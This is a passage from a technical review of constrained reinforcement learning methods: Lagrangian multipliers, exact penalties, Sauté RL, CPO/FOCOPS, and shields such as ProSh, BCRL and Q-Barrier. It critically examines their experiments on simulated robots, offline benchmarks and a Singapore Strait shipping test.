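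*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, adds a quadratic penalty for violations to the Lagrangian, an older idea from optimization. With a penalty of strength β, the best response in the two-action problem is p = 0.5 + (1 − λ)/β, provided this lies between 0 and 1. For β = 10 and λ = 0, p starts at 0.6 instead of 1. The paper's update then raises λ to 0.5, which gives p = 0.55, and next to 0.75, which gives 0.525. The violation halves each time, and p never falls below 0.5. However, a large β makes each policy problem harder to solve, and the proven number of updates is also higher, on the order of 1/ε⁶.

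### Charging for all cost or only for the excess

Many designers subtract a fixed penalty κ from the reward for each unit of cost. This is a Lagrangian method with a constant multiplier. In the two-action problem, the policy always takes the risky action when κ is below 1 and always takes the safe action when κ is above 1. The limit d does not appear in the objective, so changing it has no effect. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots that follow written instructions, rejects a fixed penalty in favor of a learned multiplier because the outcome of a fixed penalty depends heavily on a hand-picked number, and the policy can still favor high-reward behavior that exceeds the budget.

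A charge for only the expected cost above the limit behaves very differently. The policy then maximizes

J_R(π) − κ · max( 0, J_C(π) − d ),

which in the two-action problem is p − κ · max(0, p − 0.5). Up to p = 0.5, more risk brings more reward at no charge. Beyond that point, each further unit of p earns 1 and loses κ. If κ is 2, the score climbs to 0.5 at the coin toss and then falls to 0 at p = 1, so the coin toss is the only best policy. If κ is 0.8, the always-risky policy wins with a score of 0.6. The charge does not have to match λ* = 1, it only has to exceed it. Optimization theory calls such a charge an exact penalty.

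The penalty must apply to the policy's expected cost, though, not to the cost of each episode. An episode with the risky action costs 1, which is 0.5 above the limit. Penalizing that excess in each episode gives a score of p(1 − 0.5κ), which is linear in p. The best policy then always takes the risky action when κ is below 2 and always takes the safe one when κ is above 2, so it again doesn't choose between them by coin toss.

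Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built this penalty into the PPO algorithm. The result is P3O. At each update, it adds to PPO's usual loss the term

κ · max( 0, E( A_C ) + (1 − γ)( J_C − d ) ),

where the cost advantage A_C is how much more an action costs than the current policy's average from the same state. The expression in parentheses estimates by how much the new policy would exceed the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalized and the constrained update have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. In fact it must be strictly larger, because at κ = 1 every p from 0.5 to 1 scores the same in the two-action problem.

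A very large κ also causes problems. P3O estimates the new policy's performance from data that the old policy gathered, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to κ. The kink in the penalty can also make the policy overcorrect. Suppose each update changes p by 0.01 times the slope of the score. With κ = 2, p stays within about 0.01 of the limit, but with κ = 20 it rises to the limit in steps of 0.01, drops by 0.19 once it crosses, and starts again, so on average the policy uses only about 0.41 of its budget of 0.5. P3O either raises κ step by step up to a cap or keeps it fixed and puts all advantages on a common scale. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), whose objective reduces to P3O's when the current policy is over the limit, changes the weight on a linear schedule.

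SCARED combines an exact penalty with a multiplier. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for in-context reinforcement learning, with a limit on the expected cost of every episode. A separate multiplier for each episode would fix their number in advance, and the later multipliers would get fewer updates. A single ordinary multiplier would keep charging for episodes that already meet the limit. SCARED therefore uses one multiplier, charges only the excess of each episode, and updates the multiplier with the excess of the worst one:

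λ ← max( 0, λ + η · largest excess ).

In the two-action problem with η = 0.12, this λ also climbs to 1.02 in 17 rounds. But the best response is then the coin toss, which has zero excess, so the policy and multiplier stop changing. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy at any such fixed point is a best permitted policy if the duality gap is zero, but they do not prove that training reaches one. The implementation also applies its cost penalty in episodes that exceed the budget, which is closer to a penalty per episode than to the theorem's penalty on expected cost.

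### Ending the rewards when the budget is gone

For a limit that must hold in every episode, a price on average cost is the wrong tool. Sauté RL, from Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, adds the remaining budget x to the state, subtracts costs as they occur and changes the reward:

r̃(s, x, a) = r(s, a) while x ≥ 0, and −n once x < 0,

where n is a large number. What remains is an ordinary problem without a constraint. Sootla and colleagues implement the change as a wrapper around the environment, so any learning algorithm can run inside it. It needs no cost critic, no multiplier and no backup policy.

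The theory guarantees the limit in every episode only for an infinite penalty. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite case as the penalty n grows, but with a finite n the best policy may still risk exceeding the budget. Suppose a shortcut gains 5 points and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exhausting the budget with 100 steps left. If each of those steps would have earned 1 point and now earns −10, the expected loss is 0.001 × 1,100 = 1.1 points, so the best policy takes the shortcut. Because costs are never negative, an overspent budget never recovers. Every later action then earns −n, so the policy has no reason to avoid further contacts. A shield with a backup policy would switch to its most careful driving at that point.

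Sauté RL is also too strict for a designer who wants only the average to stay within the limit, as the two-action problem showed. Suppose the robot with a limit of five makes contacts at random at a steady rate. To stay within the limit in 99.9 percent of episodes, it would have to average about 1.1 contacts per episode. A policy that takes the remaining budget as an input can average more, since the robot can start fast and slow down after a few contacts, but it must still keep some budget in reserve for bad luck. If every route carries some tiny risk of overspending, an infinite penalty makes all policies equally bad, so training has no basis for preferring one over another.

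Gentler penalties, such as the capped penalty of Yu and colleagues, lie between these extremes. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also keeps the accumulated cost in the state and penalizes individual rewards. It argues that a penalty on expected cost averages over all trajectories, so the policy cannot learn from it which steps caused a violation. The paper's own reward penalty may need tuning for each environment.

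Simmer, the method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), changes the budget during training. The robot starts with a much stricter budget than the target, and Simmer gradually raises it, because in experiments bursts of cost during training were usually smaller when the budget was low. One version uses a proportional-integral controller. If the reference budget for a training round is 3 and the measured cost is 5, the error is −2, and with a gain of 0.2 the proportional part lowers the next budget by 0.4. The other version uses Q-learning to learn whether to move up or down a list of budgets. It receives a reward of 2 for lowering the budget after cost clearly exceeds it, or for raising the budget when cost is well below it. Neither version guarantees that cost stays within the limit during training.

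Sootla and colleagues also recommend the budget input for average limits. Their example is a robot whose two safe paths cross. At the crossing, it needs a record of which path it took, because switching paths would break the limit. But for an average limit with a single discount factor, Lu and colleagues note the classical result that at least one best policy depends only on the current state. Where that result applies, the budget input may make a good policy easier to learn, but it cannot raise the best achievable reward.

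### Limiting each update of the policy

Another family of methods puts the limit into the policy update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those close to the current one whose estimated cost is within the limit. In the two-action problem, p would rise in small steps and stop at 0.5. CPO has a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit after an update, but the update that the theory fully supports takes very small steps, so the practical algorithm approximates it. Zhang and colleagues criticize CPO for its approximation errors, the computationally intensive matrix inversion in each update, and the need for a recovery procedure when the current policy is too far over the limit. FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), avoids the matrix inversion. It first uses a nearly closed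 formula to find the best update over all possible policies, then trains the network to imitate the result. It has an approximate bound on the worst violation during training. Both methods depend on estimates of cost under the new policy, and neither checks individual actions.

### What each approach is good for

Unlike shields, Lagrangian methods need no backup policy and no estimate of the lowest achievable cost, only the cost of the policy they are training. They also correct some errors that a shield cannot. If a cost critic reports half the true cost everywhere, a budget shield lets the robot exceed its budget. A Lagrangian method that updates its multiplier from measured costs doubles the multiplier and ends up with the same policy as it would with an accurate critic. But if the critic gives risky and careful actions the same cost, no multiplier can steer the policy toward the careful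 ones. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Spaan and Kooij, 2026) names biased cost estimates and exploration that ignores cost as the two causes of violations in methods that reuse old data.

Lagrangian methods also have a stronger theory of optimality than ProSh when outcomes are random. In the earlier example with ten equally likely places, only one of which rewards the costly action, ProSh's equal budgets earn a tenth of the best reward. With any Lagrange multiplier between 0 and 1, a Lagrangian policy takes the costly action only where it earns the reward, and this is the best permitted policy. Using the same multiplier everywhere allows cost where it brings the most reward per unit, without dividing up a budget in advance.

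But the penalty changes behavior only through training. It doesn't affect the next action of a policy that is still exceeding its budget, and it has no effect once the policy is frozen, unless the multiplier keeps changing during deployment. A shield acts in both cases, so it makes sense to combine the two. Kwon and colleagues do this in Q-Barrier, training the underlying policy with SCARED's objectives and adding the shield for deployment.

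The order in which a shield and a Lagrangian method are applied matters. If the shield is active while the Lagrangian method trains the policy, it may hold the measured cost below the limit. The multiplier then falls to zero, and training no longer penalizes the policy for proposing costly actions.

| Method | What is limited | When enforcement acts | What must be learned | Guarantee during training | Known optimality | How it fails |
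|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | Average cost | Between policy updates | Policy, its cost, multiplier | Only for the average over many rounds | Zero duality gap; some versions have a last policy that provably converges | Swings across the limit |
| Fixed charge per unit of cost | Nothing directly | Through the reward | Policy | None | Best policy for that charge, not for a chosen limit | Overspends or wastes the budget |
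| P3O, SCARED | Average cost | When estimated cost exceeds the limit | Policy, its cost; in SCARED also the multiplier | None | Same solutions as the constrained problem if the weight is large enough | Weight too small or too large |
| Sauté RL, Simmer | Cost of every episode; in Simmer also average cost | Once the budget is spent | Policy with the budget as input | None, though Simmer starts strict | Approaches the best policy for the strict limit as the penalty grows | Too strict for an average limit; careless after overspending |
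| CPO, FOCOPS | Average cost | In each policy update | Policy, its reward and cost | Approximate bound on the violation | Improvement from update to update | Errors in estimating the new policy's cost |
| ProSh | Average cost | Before each action | Minimal-cost critic, backup policy, policy with budgets | Limit plus a term for critic error | Best reward in deterministic environments, up to critic error | Underestimated costs; equal budgets after chance events |
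| BCRL | Average cost | Through the budgets in the training data | Minimal-cost critic, policy with the budget as input | Not needed, since it learns from records | Best deterministic policy in deterministic environments | Policy strays from its examples |
| Q-Barrier | Cost of each episode, as a soft limit | Before each action | Several cost critics, encoder, underlying policy | None; at deployment, a bound on the next margin | None | Over-budget actions keep some probability |

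## Shields and their rivals in experiments

The ProSh, BCRL and Q-Barrier papers all compare their methods with unshielded rivals, but in different settings. ProSh learned from scratch by trial and error, BCRL learned from fixed records, and Q-Barrier guided a policy whose parameters no longer changed. A good result in one setting is weak evidence of how a method would perform in the other two.

### ProSh during training

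Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robots with separate reward and cost signals. In two, a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged hopper (Hopper) earn reward for moving forward fast. Each step above a speed limit, set at half the robot's top speed in training, adds 1 to the cost. The other four use either Point, a simple robot that turns and drives, or Car, which has two separately driven wheels. In the Goal tasks, the robot drives to a target among hazards. In the Circle tasks, it circles a central point without crossing a boundary. The cost limit was 5 per episode in the Goal tasks and 10 in the others.

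The experiments compared ProSh with five other methods. TD3-Lagrangian and PID-TD3 add a multiplier to TD3, the algorithm that ProSh also builds on, and PID-TD3 uses the damped update rule of Stooke and colleagues. CPO and FOCOPS limit each policy update, and PPO-Sauté stops giving rewards when the budget runs out. Every method trained for one million steps, three times per task with different random seeds.

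| Task | ProSh's cost | Rivals within the limit | ProSh's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Below the limit throughout | PID-TD3, PPO-Sauté | Similar to PID-TD3, higher than PPO-Sauté, CPO and FOCOPS |
| Hopper | Below the limit throughout | PPO-Sauté | Lower than PPO-Sauté, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| PointCircle | Below the limit after an early phase | PPO-Sauté | Higher than PPO-Sauté, similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
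| CarCircle | Below the limit after an early phase | PPO-Sauté | Higher than PPO-Sauté, very slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| PointGoal | Below the limit on average, but not in every run | PPO-Sauté | Much higher than PPO-Sauté, lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| CarGoal | Below the limit on average, but above it within one standard deviation | PPO-Sauté | Much higher than PPO-Sauté, slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

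Hamel-De le Court and colleagues conclude that ProSh offers the best trade-off between safety and performance in these tasks. The table supports this for a designer who cares about costs during training. ProSh earned more reward than PPO-Sauté, the only consistently safe rival, in five of the six tasks. But PPO-Sauté is designed to keep every episode within the limit, while ProSh only has to keep the average within it, so we would expect PPO-Sauté to lose some reward. On Hopper, PPO-Sauté met its stricter limit and still earned more than ProSh.

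CPO and FOCOPS earned more reward than ProSh in both Goal tasks, but they also exceeded the cost limit. They may have earned more only because they incurred more cost. Testing this would require raising the limit for ProSh, or lowering it for CPO and FOCOPS, until their costs matched. The size of the differences is also hard to judge because the results are shown as training curves, without a table of final values.

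The curves can also mislead about reward. In the AAMAS version, ProSh appears in two HalfCheetah plots, one with the TD3 rivals and one with the other three. The reward axis goes up to 8,000 in the first and 3,000 in the second, so one of the TD3 rivals probably earned far more than ProSh at some stage, presumably by running above the speed limit.

#### Two ways of counting cost

ProSh's guarantee applies to discounted cost, but the curves show the cost per episode, which appears to be an undiscounted sum. An undiscounted sum can be much larger. If a robot makes ten contacts at a steady rate over 1,000 steps and γ_c = 0.995, their discounted total is only about 2. A discounted limit of 10 would therefore allow about 50 contacts.

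ProSh nevertheless kept the plain sum below 10 in most tasks. Unless nearly all costs fell at the start of the episodes, its policies used only a fraction of the budget that the shield enforced. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why the curves stay below the line. The shield may have rarely let the policy use its budget, since a single draw of the backup action can restrict the robot to its lowest-cost actions. The safety margin that ProSh can subtract from the starting budget may also explain the low sums, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't include its value in their list of settings.

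The way ProSh gathers data may also lower its cost curves. In every second or third episode, the backup policy takes over partway through. If the plotted averages include these episodes, part of the low cost comes from a policy that ignores reward.

#### Tuning and missing ablations

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose ProSh's learning rates separately for each task. The main actor's rate ranges from 0.000005 in CarGoal to 0.0005 in Hopper, a factor of 100. The rival methods used the settings that OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, provides for each environment. These are reasonable starting points, but nobody adjusted them to limits of 5 and 10 or to one million steps. The lack of tuning matters most for Lagrangian methods, where the multiplier's step size determines how long the early violations last.

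The short training also puts CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté at a disadvantage. These methods are on-policy, so they discard their data after each update and usually need more steps than TD3. The results could differ after ten million steps, but a designer who wants few accidents in total has good reason to care about the first million.

TD3-Lagrangian and PID-TD3 are the closest matches to ProSh because they share its base algorithm. But they differ from it in software, learning rates, the cost critic's target and exploration, as well as in the shield. An ablation, which removes one part of a method and leaves the rest unchanged, could separate these effects, for example by training ProSh without its hybrid episodes or with a hard filter instead of the mixture. The six comparisons test only the complete method, so we can't tell from them which part kept the cost low.

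TD3-Lagrangian and PID-TD3 may also be weak examples of off-policy methods without a shield. ProSh's comparison leaves out COX-Q, a 2026 method by Li and colleagues that addresses the causes of cost-limit violations without using a shield. The failures of the two TD3 methods are therefore weak evidence that off-policy learning needs a shield to stay within a limit.

### BCRL on recorded data

*Beyond Hard Constraints* has a much larger test. It uses DSRL, a benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning with 38 tasks: 21 in SafetyGym, eight in BulletGym and nine in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Each task comes with a fixed record of earlier behavior. An algorithm trains on the record alone, and a simulator then scores the finished policy.

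The scores are normalized so that tasks with different units can be averaged. A reward of 0 means the lowest return in the benchmark's reference range, and 1 means the highest. The cost is divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation. (A formula in the appendix instead divides by the range of recorded costs, but many reported values are far above 1, which fits only division by the limit.) Each result averages three training seeds and three cost limits, with 20 test episodes per combination. The limits were 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGym and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere.

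The table gives the average reward, followed by the average cost.

| Method | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
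| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

The first five methods can handle different limits after training once. CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. CAPS trains several policies and switches between them according to the remaining budget. CCAC and LSPC first train a generative model of the recorded behavior. The last four methods need separate training for each limit. Of these, BCQ-Lagrangian uses a Lagrange multiplier, and BC-Safe imitates the recorded episodes that stayed within the limit.

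BCRL kept its average cost below the limit in all 38 tasks. CAPS did so in 34, BC-Safe in 31, CDT in 21 and BCQ-Lagrangian in 8. In HalfCheetah, BCQ-Lagrangian's cost was eighteen times the limit.

The Lagrangian approach does poorly here, but offline training removes one of its main strengths, which is correcting the multiplier from measured costs. The method has to rely on a critic's estimate instead, so if the critic underestimates the cost, the multiplier stays too low. The result is therefore weak evidence about Lagrangian methods that can interact with their environment. *Beyond Hard Constraints* also takes the scores of the four separately trained methods from the DSRL benchmark. This avoids bias from having a competitor run them, but the methods received no further tuning.

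BCRL's advantage in reward is less clear. Among the methods whose average cost was below the limit, it led CAPS by 0.02 in SafetyGym and 0.01 in BulletGym. Even BC-Safe trailed it by only 0.04 and 0.06, respectively. BCRL's lead was large only in MetaDrive, where it scored 0.69 and CDT scored 0.42.

In the nine of 21 SafetyGym tasks where CDT stayed within the cost limit, it earned an average reward of 0.60 at a cost of 0.47, while BCRL earned 0.54 at a cost of 0.57. CDT's higher reward in SafetyGym therefore does not come only from exceeding the limit. This selection favors CDT because it leaves out the tasks in which CDT failed. Still, it suggests that BCRL's main strength is failing less often, and that a designer could do better with CDT on the tasks it handles well.

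#### How secure is 38 out of 38?

A task counts as safe if the normalized cost, averaged over all three limits, is below 1. This average can hide violations at the strictest limit. For example, if a policy's cost is 30 under a limit of 20 and 24 under limits of 40 and 80, the normalized costs are 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3. These average 0.8, so the task counts as safe.

The result also depends on the expectile τ, which sets how heavily the cost critic weights the lowest recorded costs. *Beyond Hard Constraints* uses 0.3 in SafetyGym, 0.2 in BulletGym and 0.4 in MetaDrive, and it tests other values on eight tasks. The table shows the normalized cost for five of these tasks.

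| Task | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (SafetyGym) | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Swimmer (SafetyGym) | 2.19 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| PointPush2 (SafetyGym) | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| BallRun (BulletGym) | 0.07 | 3.09 | 3.79 |
| DroneRun (BulletGym) | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

With τ = 0.2 in SafetyGym or 0.3 in BulletGym, the agent would have violated the limit in several of these tasks. In most tasks a larger τ lowers the cost, as expected, because it raises the critic's estimates and so makes the budget test stricter. It can also eliminate the reward, which in DroneRun fell from 0.58 at τ = 0.2 to −0.01 at τ = 0.4. The trend is reversed in BallRun, for no obvious reason.

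The developers chose the settings through manual experiments and an automated search. If they scored the candidates in the simulator, as is usual, they used information that a real offline user would not have. A shipping company, for example, can't test three values of τ in the Singapore Strait and keep the one with the fewest close encounters.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* raises a similar objection to the original evaluation of LSPC, which used the simulator to help pick the best policy from a long training run. Its main comparison therefore uses LSPC's final policy after a shorter run. The appendix also compares the best policy from each method. There, BCRL earned more on average in SafetyGym (0.41 against 0.32), while LSPC earned slightly more in MetaDrive (0.72 against 0.68) at about half of BCRL's cost. LSPC's violations in the main comparison thus seem to depend heavily on when its training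 stops.

Another test in the appendix shows how much BCRL depends on its cost critic. The developers stopped training the critic early and then used it to train the policy.

| Task | 20% of critic training | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| CarCircle2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
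| HalfCheetah | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The paper calls the effect minor. That fits the last four tasks, but in CarCircle2 the cost with the half-trained critic was more than six times the cost with the fully trained one. In both CarCircle tasks, the policy was still over the limit after 80 percent of the critic's training. A user without a simulator could not directly tell that the critic needed more training.

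#### The budget at test time

The tests count plain costs over episodes of limited length, whereas BCRL's critic and its guarantee use discounted costs. BCRL deals with this mismatch by converting the budget at every step. If H is the maximum length of an episode, t the number of steps taken and C the cost so far, the policy receives the budget

x = (d − C)/(H − t) · (1 − γ^(H − t))/(1 − γ).

The first factor spreads the remaining allowance evenly over the remaining steps. The second sums these equal shares with discounting. With a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the budget starts at about 2. If the robot has no contacts in the first 900 steps, the budget rises to about 12.7.

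This conversion makes the comparison with the limit fairer than it is for ProSh. But it subtracts the actual cost, even for the version of BCRL that learned with soft budget-tracking. The proof for soft budget-tracking assumes that the budget also follows the soft rule during execution, so it doesn't cover the policies that the benchmark scored, and their low costs are only experimental evidence.

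#### A grid world and a shipping lane

In a small grid world, *Beyond Hard Constraints* compares BCRL with the best possible policy. Each step earns −1 until the agent reaches its target, and the agent sometimes slips in an unintended direction. Because the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can compute the exact optimum. BCRL also gets the exact costs-to-go, up to some rounding of the budget, so its small loss of reward comes from the budget rule rather than from critic errors. When slips are very frequent, no policy meets the limit, so there is no optimum to compare with.

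The test closest to a real application uses ship tracks from the Singapore Strait. One simulated ship follows the learned policy, while the surrounding ships repeat their recorded routes. The developers selected the most crowded fifth of the scenarios and ran 100 episodes for each of three seeds. A trip succeeds if the ship gets within 200 meters of its destination.

| Pilot | Time within 555 meters of another ship | Successful trips | Average distance from the captain's route |
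|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

BCRL completed the most trips of the four learned policies and stayed closest to the captains' routes. CCAC never reached its destination and traveled at almost five times the captains' average speed, so its low rate of close encounters has little value.

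The improvement of 4 percentage points over the captains is modest, only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 3 points, and BCRL failed to arrive in about one trip in eight. The surrounding ships also can't react, whereas a real vessel might give way to an approaching ship, or turn into its path while trying to. The comparison doesn't include a Lagrangian method, so it shows that BCRL can learn plausible navigation from records, but not that it does so better than training with a penalty.

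### Q-Barrier on top of a trained policy

Q-Barrier's main rival is SCARED, which also trains Q-Barrier's underlying policy. SCARED uses a multiplier and an exact penalty in training, so the comparison roughly measures what a shield adds to a policy that has already learned to respect a budget.

Kwon and colleagues tested Q-Barrier and SCARED on 100 new tasks in each of five environments. In the grid world SafeDarkRoom and the two navigation environments, goals and hazards shifted from the center toward the edges between training and testing. In the two running environments, the test tasks had new target speeds from the same range as in training. The table shows how Q-Barrier's results differed from SCARED's, averaged over a range of budgets.

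| Environment | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

A separate test tracked the agents across episodes. In SafeDarkRoom, Q-Barrier had a higher mean return than SCARED (0.90 versus 0.62) and a lower mean cost (0.87 versus 1.66). In Ant, Q-Barrier also had a higher return (324 versus 248) and a lower cost (0.34 versus 1.34). In HalfCheetah, its cost was lower (0.35 versus 1.84), but so was its return (154 versus 253).

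In the two navigation environments, Q-Barrier had a higher cost than SCARED at first, but a lower one from episode 3 in Point and episode 2 in Car. Kwon and colleagues report reductions of 25.3 and 19.7 percent, but these averages start at the episode where Q-Barrier's cost became lower. Over all episodes, which is how the budget test measures cost, the reductions were only 2.1 and 1.0 percent. The benefit in these environments is a higher return at about the same cost.

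#### Lower cost than the budget required

Designers do not always ask for a lower cost. In Point and Car, the budgets ranged from 10 to 50, but SCARED's costs over the later episodes averaged only 4.0 and 2.95, respectively. SCARED was already well within budget on average, so reducing its cost further did not fix a violation.

In HalfCheetah, the budgets ranged from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5. SCARED's average cost of 1.84 was below that average, although it may have exceeded the smallest budgets. Q-Barrier used about a seventh of the average budget but gave up 39 percent of the return, which is mostly a loss for a designer who only wants the limit to hold but may be worthwhile for one who wants as little cost as possible.

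Q-Barrier's average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the model and the critic, which are enough to cause a violation when almost no cost is allowed. The soft override rule probably contributes, since it no longer depends on the budget once every candidate action exceeds the budget.

One of Q-Barrier's clearest successes also came at a small budget. In SafeDarkRoom, with a budget near 1, its return over all episodes exceeded 40 while its cost stayed within the limit. SCARED's return stayed below 10 because it became too cautious to use its budget.

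#### Is it the shield?

The return rises with a shield, even though a shield can only move probability away from actions the policy would otherwise take. One possible reason is that the policy is imperfect, and some of the actions it wrongly favors are both costly and unrewarding. Another is that Q-Barrier's additional prediction tasks also train the encoder that the policy uses, so its policy differs from SCARED's even before the shield is applied.

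Earlier results for SafeDarkRoom suggest that this matters.

| Version | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED, no shield | 0.62 | 1.66 |
| Q-Barrier without prediction tasks, shield at a tenth of its strength | 0.78 | 1.82 |
| Q-Barrier without prediction tasks, shield at full strength | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| Complete Q-Barrier | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The second and third versions come from one experiment and differ only in the strength of the shield. Strengthening the shield from very weak to normal hardly changed either number. The large drop in cost appeared only when the prediction tasks were present. These tasks may have helped by making the critic accurate enough for the shield to work, or by making the policy better at recognizing hazards. Testing the complete Q-Barrier agent with its shield switched off could distinguish between these explanations. The published gains over SCARED reflect the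 combined effect of all the agent's components.

In other respects, this comparison is fairer than ProSh's. Moeini and Kwon led the development of both SCARED and its main rival, Q-Barrier, so they knew how to train the rival well. SCARED and Q-Barrier trained for the same number of epochs, and Kwon and colleagues tuned the other rivals' settings. However, the error bands in the plots show only the variation across the 100 test tasks, not how much the results would change if the developers retrained both agents from a different starting point.

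### Few training runs and few rare accidents

ProSh and BCRL each use three training runs per task and setting, which leaves wide margins of error. If three runs had average costs of 8, 9 and 10 under a limit of 10, the mean would be 9, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 6.5 to 11.5, so the method's true average could well be over the limit. Consistent results across tasks partly make up for this, especially for BCRL, whose 38 favorable results are unlikely to be luck alone. Consistency doesn't rule out an error that affects all tasks in the same way, such as one caused by choosing settings with the simulator's help.

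More runs would have been feasible for ProSh. One run took about four hours on a single graphics card, so going from three to ten runs on each of the six tasks would have added about 170 hours of computing, and a cluster can do the runs in parallel.

A direct test of shields against Lagrangian methods would train a single algorithm, such as TD3, in four versions: plain, with a multiplier, with a shield, and with both. All four would use the same critics, exploration and amount of tuning, and the test would count costs as the limit defines them. None of the three comparisons has this design. The version with both would also show whether the shield drives the multiplier to zero in practice.

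The costs in these benchmarks are also unusually easy to learn. Exceeding the speed limit or touching a hazard happens often, incurs a cost of 1 and lets the episode continue, so the critic trains on thousands of examples. Rare and severe accidents are much harder to learn, and the tests could easily miss them. BCRL's scores come from 180 test episodes per task. A policy that caused a serious accident in one episode out of a thousand would have an 84 percent chance of completing all 180 without one.
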